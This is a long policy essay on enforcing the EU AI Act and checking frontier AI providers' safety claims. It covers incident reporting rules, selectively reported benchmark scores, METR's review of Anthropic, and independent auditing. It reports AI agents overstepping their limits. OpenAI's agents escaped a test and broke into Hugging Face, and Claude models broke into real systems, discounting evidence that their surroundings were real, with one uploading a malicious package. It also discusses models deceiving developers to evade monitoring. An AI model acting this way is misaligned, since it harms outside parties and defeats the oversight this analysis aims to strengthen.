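In November, the Commission asked the two companies more specific questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

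By 6 December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It had therefore used only the first and mildest of its powers on the two companies.

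The lack of fines isn't yet a sign of weakness. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whose main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months. Although none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, platforms that had treated the law as a formality began to take it more seriously. Speed is more of a concern, because leading models now come out so often that a case lasting a year may end with a ruling on a model that its provider has already replaced.

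### When a breach pays

A provider that cares only about money will break a rule if it stands to gain more than it expects to lose. A breach therefore does not pay when:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

For a provider with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of that, or $600 million. If the regulator has a 5% chance of detecting the breach, the expected penalty is $30 million. At 20%, it is $120 million.

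Suppose the provider could save $50 million by cutting back its safety tests, or make an extra $150 million by releasing a model before finishing them. In the table, the Commission is assumed to impose the maximum fine whenever it detects a breach.

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Deters a $50 million gain? | Deters a $150 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $30 million | No | No |
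| 10% | $60 million | Yes | No |
| 20% | $120 million | Yes | No |
| 30% | $180 million | Yes | Yes |

Selective inspection could easily leave the chance of detection near the bottom of that range. If 20 models matter in a given year and the AI Office thoroughly evaluates four of them at random, each model has a 20% chance of being evaluated. If an evaluation uncovers a hidden breach one time in four, the overall chance of detection is 5%. To reach 20% by inspection alone, the Office would have to evaluate 16 of the 20 models, which would require growing from 40 staff to roughly 160.

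If outside researchers also had a 16% chance of exposing the breach, independent of the AI Office's 5%, the combined chance would be about 20%. The provider's expected penalty would rise by $90 million, even though the researchers can't fine anyone or order anything. In this example, they would add about as much deterrence as 120 more staff at the Office. They could also tell the Office which models look suspicious, so that it doesn't have to choose its four at random.

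The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what it would take for researchers to help. Researchers would have to find breaches that the Office would otherwise miss, and Office staff would have to read and confirm their work. The findings would also have to support a legal case, which is difficult. A researcher who gets dangerous instructions out of a supposedly safe model has shown that its safeguards failed. But the provider can answer that it tested the model honestly with a different set-up, and the Commission would still have to prove intent or negligence.

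The simple formula probably overstates the threat of a fine. The $600 million is a maximum, and the Commission may well choose a much smaller sum. It also has to prove its case and defend it in court. If it succeeds in half the cases it detects, a 20% chance of detection becomes a 10% chance of a fine. The maximum is also lower relative to current turnover for fast-growing companies, because it depends on the previous year's turnover. For a company that doubles its turnover every year, 3% of last year's turnover is 1.5% of this year's.

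On the other hand, a provider may fear losing the European market more than any fine. If it makes a quarter of its $20 billion in annual sales in the EU, a three-month withdrawal would cost it $1.25 billion, about twice the maximum fine. Getting caught could also bring bad publicity and lawsuits. Penalties of any size are less of a deterrent to a provider that believes its tests are adequate, because it doesn't think it is taking a risk.

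### Incidents that providers may not have to report

A regulator that relies on documents depends on what the law requires providers to write down, and American state laws can require little. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

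The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls or monitoring. It applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena applied the definition to the incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. The incident may meet the condition that the test not be designed to provoke deception, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill. But the agents may simply have used every available means to solve their task, without deceiving anyone. It is even harder to show a link to a future catastrophe, because the break-in injured nobody and cost relatively little.

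The definition also gets the order of events wrong, because a report is supposed to prompt an investigation, but officials would often need to investigate first to learn whether a model had deceived its developer. Even a compulsory report need contain little more than the date and a short summary. A provider with no duty to report faces no penalty for keeping quiet, so under the deterrence formula a higher chance of detection makes no difference.

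New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, so an incident it leaves out is not reportable in any of the three states. New York may enforce its law more actively. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) reported in November that the state's attorney general had set up a dedicated unit. More enforcement staff make New York more likely to catch a provider that hides a reportable incident, but they can't change which incidents the law covers.

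EU law appears to cover more incidents. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act, though future incidents may not be. EU reports also contain more information. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a provider must describe any failure of its safeguards and any related pattern it has noticed, which can include near misses. A provider that reasonably suspects a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure must report it within two days.

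A wider duty to report could leave an office of 40 with more trivial reports than it can handle. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a brief notice at first and a fuller account later, and that they report less urgent events periodically. They also point out that, when reporting is voluntary, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents early, and they are now the two companies facing formal investigations. A rival with a similar incident might decide to say nothing unless the law clearly required a report.

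### Testing before release

Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and the AI Act exempts research activities. Lawyers cited by Constantin say this exemption means the Act doesn't cover such testing. But people familiar with the Commission's plans, cited by Stanciuc, say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The Commission has a reasonable argument for at least some tests. It would be odd for Article 55 to require adversarial testing if the law did not cover a provider that ran a test so carelessly that the model attacked someone else's computers. The argument is stronger for a model already on sale than for one the provider has never released, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on two models, one of them unreleased. The EU's courts may eventually have to decide which tests count as research.

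Even if it won that argument, the Commission would still have less power over unreleased models. Its most serious threat is to order a model withdrawn from the market, but a provider that uses a model only inside the company has nothing to withdraw. Arnold and Llerena expect such models to become more important. Developers are likely to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own systems, which will often be more capable than anything on sale and may run with fewer safeguards.

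Outside researchers might fill this gap for released models, but those with only a customer's access can't test an unreleased one, so they add almost nothing to the chance of detection. The regulator has to rely on employees who come forward, victims who notice an attack, or evaluators to whom the provider gives internal access. The AI Office's whistleblower tool may therefore matter more for unreleased models than its complaint tool.

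### Declarations that someone has to check

In November 2026, three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the European Council, the body of the EU's national leaders. They were joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories ask the EU to follow up its information requests with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including claims about computing use and evaluation results.

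These groups campaign for stricter enforcement, and Pour Demain also proposed the minimum of 160 staff. But they have found the weakest point in the comparison with taxes. A tax authority can check a person's declaration against reports from employers and banks, which have little reason to lie for that person. The AI Office has few comparable sources. If a provider says its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, the Office may have only the provider's own tests to check that against.

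Some declarations are easier to check than others. The computing a provider uses leaves traces in invoices, electricity bills and data-centre logs, so an investigator with the power to demand these records could expose a false claim about the amount without running the model. Legal powers can also replace a good deal of testing when a regulator needs to check whether a provider carried out an assessment or reported an incident on time.

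A claim about what a model can't do is different, because complete and honest records may still support a wrong conclusion. If the provider did too little to draw out the model's abilities, its documents would accurately describe a test that missed the danger. An expert might notice the weakness from the documents, but someone would have to run a better test to find out what the model can do.

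## Why a provider's own test results are not enough

Providers already run far more tests than any regulator could. Most published benchmark scores for the leading models come from the companies that built them, and independent confirmation arrives weeks to months after release, as Amin notes in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026). If the providers' results were reliable, a regulator could read them and use its staff for other work.

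A provider has a financial interest in how its model scores, and it chooses which tests to run and which scores to publish. It withholds details that other people would need to repeat the tests. It also makes honest mistakes, and may never look for a danger that nobody at the company has thought of.

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Financial interest | Someone with nothing to gain from the result runs the test |
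| Choice over tests and scores | The provider names its tests in advance and publishes every score |
| Withheld detail | A checker sees the detail, in confidence if publishing it would be risky |
| Honest mistakes and blind spots | People with other ideas about what could go wrong test the model again |

A provider can solve one of these problems without solving the others. A company that published every detail of its tests would still have chosen which tests to run, and a company under no pressure from rivals or investors would still make mistakes.

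### What a provider gains from a good score

Providers want high scores on tests of ability and low scores on tests of danger, but sometimes both tests measure the same skill. For example, the ability to find flaws in software helps sell a coding assistant but also worries regulators. A provider could give its model a large computing budget for the ability test and a small one for the danger test, and describe both tests accurately. If the provider publishes both set-ups, an outsider could catch this by comparing them, without running the model.

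In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own products, just as companies can't audit their own accounts and drug firms can't approve their own drugs. They still call many of the companies' self-evaluations methodologically sophisticated. Their firm, Forum AI, builds independent evaluations, so it would gain if more people accepted the argument. The comparison with accounting is also imperfect, because auditors apply detailed shared rules, while AI testers have few agreed standards for what counts as a pass.

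A company could limit the problem by giving real power to someone whose job doesn't depend on the next launch. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) looked for such arrangements in the safety policies of twelve providers, using 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven providers scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The study measures written commitments, so a company with a good internal auditor would still score zero on internal audit if its policy didn't mention one.

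All this shows a motive and a lack of internal restraint, but it doesn't show that any provider has invented a safety result. In the cases below, the numbers were true but gave readers the wrong impression.

### The best of ten

Suppose a model's true score on a benchmark is 70. Chance variation in the questions and the model's answers gives measured scores a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two-thirds fall between 68 and 72. If a provider tests ten equally good variants once each and publishes only the best score, the published score will average about 73.

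The best of ten scores falls below a given level only if all ten do. If each score has a chance *p* of falling below that level, the chance that all ten do is *p*<sup>10</sup>. The best score has an even chance of falling below the level when *p*<sup>10</sup> = 0.5, which gives *p* = 0.933. On a bell curve, that level is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 3 points here. The average best score is slightly higher, at 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 3.1 points.

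| Equally good variants tested | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

The provider's statement is true, since the variant did score 73, but the winner would average 70 if the provider tested it again on fresh questions. The calculation assumes that the ten errors are independent. If all the variants answer the same questions, their errors are partly correlated and the excess is smaller.

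Someone who repeats the test once will struggle to notice the problem. The new score will be about 3 points lower on average, but both scores contain random error, so a single gap of that size could easily be chance. A checker who routinely repeated the test, covering twenty of the provider's models, would know the average gap to within about half a point, which is precise enough to make the pattern clear.

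Choosing which score to report can do more harm when a company has promised to act if a score passes a threshold. If the threshold on a test of dangerous ability is 20% and a model's true score is 21%, a single honest test with the same random error would put the model below the threshold 31% of the time. The lowest of ten scores would fall below it more than 97% of the time.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

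Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. On 5 April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a rating of 1,417 for one called Maverick, enough for second place. Meta said in a note in the announcement that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", and the Maverick that people could download was a different model.

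Users noticed within days. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and tightened their policy. The downloadable version came 32nd when they rated it. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants and had optimised this one for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at the company, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained its models on test questions.

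At the end of that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the leaderboard's operators had let a few companies test many variants in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta had tested 27 variants in a single month before the Llama 4 release. The study examined 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025.

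In November 2024, researchers at Cohere, a smaller provider, asked the operators why voters so rarely saw its model, and learned in those conversations that some companies were testing several variants privately. The operators published their testing policy that December, but readers of the leaderboard didn't learn how many variants Meta had tried until the paper came out.

To measure the role of luck, the researchers also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings 17 points apart. In a simulation, testing ten variants and keeping the best raised the top rating by about 100 points. For the best of ten to gain that much, the variants' ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, which seems far more than luck alone would produce. Much of the simulated gain therefore probably comes from real differences in how much voters like each variant. Choosing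 the most popular variant is ordinary product development if the company then releases it, but Meta advertised the rating of one model and let people download another.

The Arena's operators disputed the paper, saying that a company isn't treating anyone unfairly by submitting more models than its rivals, and that there was little sense in showing ratings for models the public couldn't use. Many of the paper's writers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this. Still, the operators' defence doesn't remove the excess due to luck. Singh and colleagues propose publishing every score permanently and capping the number of private variants, for example at three per provider.

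Singh and colleagues also found that large providers had a second advantage, which was access to more of the Arena's data. OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, shared less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Publishing every score wouldn't fix this, because a model trained on similar questions will do well on every attempt.

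Chatbot Arena measures popularity, and nobody has shown that a provider selectively reported the results of danger tests in the same way. But a provider that tests several versions of a model before release can choose which results to report, and outsiders usually can't tell how many tests it ran.

### Who knew that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath

A benchmark made by an outside organisation can also depend on a provider. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation, introduced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of new problems written by professional mathematicians. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored more than 25%. The same day, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support for the benchmark.

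Many of the mathematicians who had written problems still didn't know about Epoch's partnership with OpenAI, and in January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained about this on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied that Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. It had promised, but only verbally, not to train models on them, and Epoch was keeping some problems back so that it could check results itself.

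Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company downloaded the problems only after it had finalized o3's training data, and did not use them to guide the model's development. Nobody has shown otherwise. But when o3 became available in April 2025, Epoch tested it and it scored about 10%.

That gap doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because any of three differences could explain a large drop: OpenAI had said its December figure took very heavy computing, the released model was a different version, and Epoch used a different set of problems. Still, people who bought o3 because of the announcement got a model that did much worse under ordinary conditions. Disclosing the funding earlier would have let contributors and readers judge the benchmark's independence, but finding the gap between 25% and 10% required an outsider to test the version on sale.

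### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers its models up to mid-July. One of its topics is how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Faster research leaves less time between models to find and fix dangers.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an Anthropic report on how much AI had sped up research. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which the nonprofit evaluator METR also read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

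METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It argued that Anthropic had understated the speed-up. As with the best of ten, the public wording could be true and still mislead, because a reader told that the speed-up was "less than 2" might reasonably imagine 1.3.

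METR could make this criticism only because Anthropic gave it access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training, staffing and AI use. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but did not ask to try the models and were not given the chance. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR took no payment but used free tokens from the company, mostly to analyse data.

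From this evidence, METR estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the figure from 1.9 to 1.4.

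METR's October estimate can't by itself show that the August report was wrong, because the two used different comparisons. The August figure described how much faster AI made research than it would have been without AI. METR compared recent progress with earlier progress, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Anthropic's own private report is better evidence of understatement, because it gave a less reassuring account of the same number at the same time.

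METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR could publish its main conclusions, and its agreement allowed it to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include an analysis of what might slow the acceleration down.

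Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

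The reason is plausible, and not just commercially, because methods for speeding up AI research could also worsen a race between companies. But it is a reason to keep the evidence from rivals and the public, not from a regulator bound by confidentiality. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report, and wants the US Congress to demand the full version.

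An earlier METR review had weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the interviews and data that METR obtained for its later assessment. The review may have gone unredacted because it contained less that a company would want to hide.

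### How much providers publish

Unlike METR, most outsiders have only what providers choose to publish, and providers have been publishing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models and practices. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites an average score of 40 in 2025 and, using a weighted average of leading developers, a fall of 9 points in a year. The index's own simple average fell further, from 58 to 40, but the 2025 edition added companies and changed some of the questions, so part of that drop may not reflect greater secrecy.

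Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models. No major developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Without knowing the overlap, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also list what safety claims typically leave out. A developer may announce that its model refuses 94% of harmful requests without releasing the requests or the instructions it gave to the people scoring the answers. A developer that reports that outside testers found its model gave no worrying help with biological weapons almost never publishes the testing procedure or explains what level of help it would have found worrying. The researchers argue that this reverses scientific practice, because developers provide the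 least evidence for the claims with the greatest consequences.

Some of that evidence is dangerous to publish. A full set of prompts for testing biological weapons knowledge, for example, could help someone build such a weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore suggest three levels of disclosure for research papers. Ordinary test materials would be public. Reviewers would examine dangerous materials in confidence. If a company couldn't show its evidence even to those reviewers, it could still mention the result, but not use it to argue that a model was safe to release. The last rule seems the most useful, because it gives companies a reason to show reviewers their evidence without forcing anyone to publish dangerous material.

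Even companies that give away their models' weights publish little about how they tested them. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, took a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models and looked for evidence behind their claims:

| What the reports contained | Reports out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Any evaluation by a third party | 8 |
| Rival models tested again under one set-up | 8 |
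| Some or all comparison scores copied from other reports | 22 |
| More than one training run, or the spread between runs | 4 |
| Computing used for training | 12 |
| Training data mixture, number of tokens and computing together | 1 |

Scores copied from a rival provider can mislead, because the rival's testers may have used different elicitation methods. None of the 26 reports from 2024 onwards gave the spread in scores between training runs, so a reader who sees one model beat another by 2 points can't tell whether a second training run would have reversed the order.

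Language models did the coding for this study, and no person has checked it yet, although a script confirmed that every quotation existed. The sample also leaves out models with no linked research paper, and those models are probably less well documented. A missing third-party evaluation is less serious for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because anybody with enough computing power can download the open model and run the test.

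### Mistakes nobody intended

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Part of its evidence was a staff survey about how people used the model. Anthropic counted one missing response as a "no" when it summarised the answers.

One response matters in a small survey, and METR also criticised the sample size, the wording and the choice of answers. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic's conclusion seems to be right, but its argument was inadequate, and someone who read only the conclusion would not have known that.

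A more serious mistake lasted eleven months. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The filters did not run on conversations between its models and contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier. Anyone at Anthropic who said during those months that the filters covered its models would have been partly wrong, even if they sincerely believed it.

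Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the danger was probably lower than one might assume from the 133 million conversations. The mistake also shows a limit of outside testing. A tester with an ordinary customer's account would presumably have found the filters working. Only someone who could inspect Anthropic's internal systems, or ask which conversations the filters covered, had a good chance of finding the gap.

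Stelling and colleagues found that most providers scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already identified. The providers' policies concentrate on familiar categories, such as biological weapons and hacking.

Old tests can also become less informative as models improve. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguished between its models because the models did so well on them, according to ai.rud.is. The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence.

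### What providers do better than outsiders

None of this makes outsiders' tests better than a provider's. The provider knows what is in the training data and can examine versions of the model from every stage of training. Months before release, its staff can switch off safeguards, read the model's hidden reasoning and use as much computing power as they like.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, conclude that AI companies are best placed to track how far AI is automating their research, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable. They expect companies to hesitate to share such figures because of competition and fear of regulators, and they want continuing tests of models' abilities to be done outside the companies.

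Providers also have reasons to be honest, including the EU's fines for misleading the Commission. Stelling and colleagues report that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a provider violates its own safety framework. That is a small sum for a company worth many billions, and the threat of a fine may also lead providers to promise less. Most of the twelve frameworks already use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. Reputation may be a stronger pressure. Meta got a few days of good publicity for placing second on Chatbot Arena, then faced a long argument about whether anyone could trust its scores.

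Some providers publish findings that reflect badly on them. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company said that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

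Anthropic deserves credit for this, but break-ins are difficult to keep secret. The victims might have noticed the attacks and gone public themselves. OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, so regulators and journalists were looking for similar cases. EU law may have required a report anyway.

The August report is better evidence of candour. Anthropic revealed a gap in its biological weapons filters that no outsider seems to have been close to discovering. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and disclosed an unreleased model that it had no plans to sell. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had doubted these reports would be useful but changed his mind after reading such admissions. His praise depends on the company not "silently omitting the worst of it", which a reader cannot check from the report itself, however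 much it admits.

### Finding a danger and ruling one out

A single success in a provider's own test is enough to show that a model can do something. If Anthropic publishes a record of its model breaking into a computer, the model has that ability, and Anthropic had no obvious motive to invent the record. A failure on the same test is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the test may not have been good enough to bring it out.

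A published warning can be much stronger evidence than a reassuring result. As a made-up example, suppose 20 of 100 new models have a serious hidden danger. Providers find and publish the danger in 8 of the 20, and raise a false alarm about 4 of the 80 safe models. Of the 12 models with a published warning, 8 are dangerous, so a warning raises the estimated chance of danger from 20% to 67%. The other 88 models come with reassuring results, but 12 of them are dangerous, so a reassuring result lowers the estimate only from 20% to about 14%.

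If outsiders then found the danger in half of the 12 dangerous models that providers had missed, 82 models would remain with no warning, and 6 of them, or about 7%, would be dangerous. Whether the providers missed those dangers through self-interest, selective reporting or honest error does not change this calculation, but it matters a great deal for how outsiders should look. If a provider ran a good test and hid the result, access to its records is the quickest way to find out, but if it never ran the right test, someone has to test the model again.

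## What makes an outside check independent

An evaluator is independent to the extent that it can choose what to test, run the test, publish the result and continue its work without the provider's consent. An outsider can run tests that the provider skipped, but if the provider picks and pays the evaluator and edits the report, it may get much the same reassurance as it would from its own staff.

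Six questions help to judge any particular arrangement:

1. Who chooses the evaluator?
2. Who pays?
3. Who sets the questions?
4. Who controls the model and the computing power?
5. Who decides what the evaluator may publish?
6. Who can end the arrangement?

Evaluators are often independent in some respects but not others, so independence is a matter of degree. People can easily overlook who has the power to end the arrangement, because the subject may never come up. An evaluator that expects a harsh report to end its access may soften the report without being asked.

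Independence also doesn't make a test good. Someone typing questions into a free chatbot needs almost nobody's approval, but will probably learn nothing useful.

### When the polluter pays the auditor

The best evidence on choosing and paying evaluators comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants hired and paid private firms to visit three times a year and measure the pollution in their air and wastewater. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system with sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report.

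Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. So some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under a new system:

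- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

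Near the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors didn't expect a second visit. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had put 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% belonged. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

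Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new one, where they didn't have to please a client. So the new rules changed how auditors behaved, rather than just attracting more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Plants had good reason to fear an honest reading, because in the year before the experiment the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten plants in the sample. Gujarat later adopted part of the system. Guidelines from 2015 require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and 3ie (2019), which supported the study, reports that the regulator also adopted the fixed fee.

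### What carries over to AI

An AI evaluator that hopes for another contract has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. Gujarat already had certificates, rotation and the threat of disqualification when almost three in ten readings were false, so similar rules would probably not be enough for AI either.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so it is harder to say which would help most. They think the parts depend on each other. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can bribe even an auditor who receives a fixed fee. If the plant still chooses its auditor, repeat readings help less, because a reputation for leniency keeps bringing the auditor business.

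Some of the Gujarat package would be hard to copy for AI. Gujarat has a numerical limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, so a second reading ten days later can expose a false first reading. AI tests rarely have an agreed pass mark, and two honest testers can get very different scores from the same model, as happened with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Paying evaluators for accuracy requires a way to establish the right answer.

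Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 firms audited plants in the study. Only a handful of organisations can thoroughly test a leading AI model, so assigning them at random would often send a hacking specialist to study biological weapons. The fixed fee in Gujarat was about $900, while a serious AI investigation can use computing worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The closest proposal to Gujarat's central pool is Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, under which AI companies would pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. Evaluators would no longer have to please the company they were testing. But all the companies benefit from lenient tests, so the fund would need managers whom they couldn't appoint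 or dismiss, just as Gujarat's plants did not run the pool that paid their auditors.

### Designing a test and being able to run it

Gujarat's auditors could measure a plant's smoke with standard equipment, but an AI evaluator often has to use the provider's model and computers, and sometimes its money. Sumaya Nur Adan of the University of Oxford and six colleagues examine this dependence in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, using a framework called PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence).

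They divide power into two kinds. Design authority is control over what an evaluation tests and how testers score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. Access covers the terms on which an evaluator gets these resources, such as how long it can keep them, and adequacy is whether the resources are good enough for the purpose. Independence is the ability to choose a target, run the test, publish and keep going without someone else's approval.

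Under the framework, a charity's grant counts as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, because no AI provider can withdraw it. Free credits from a provider count only partly, because the provider can withdraw them. An evaluator can therefore accept outside money and still be independent, depending on who can withdraw the money.

Adan and colleagues applied PAAI to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025:

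| | Others control the infrastructure, or the project used none | The evaluator controls some or all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Others control most or all of the design | 4 projects | 0 projects |
| The evaluator controls the design | 5 projects | 3 projects |

Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona. Their staff received credit for collecting the images but did not design the test or analyse the results. The study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics chip, so they weren't excluded for lack of expensive hardware. AfroBench compared models in 64 African languages but depended on temporary credits from two providers.

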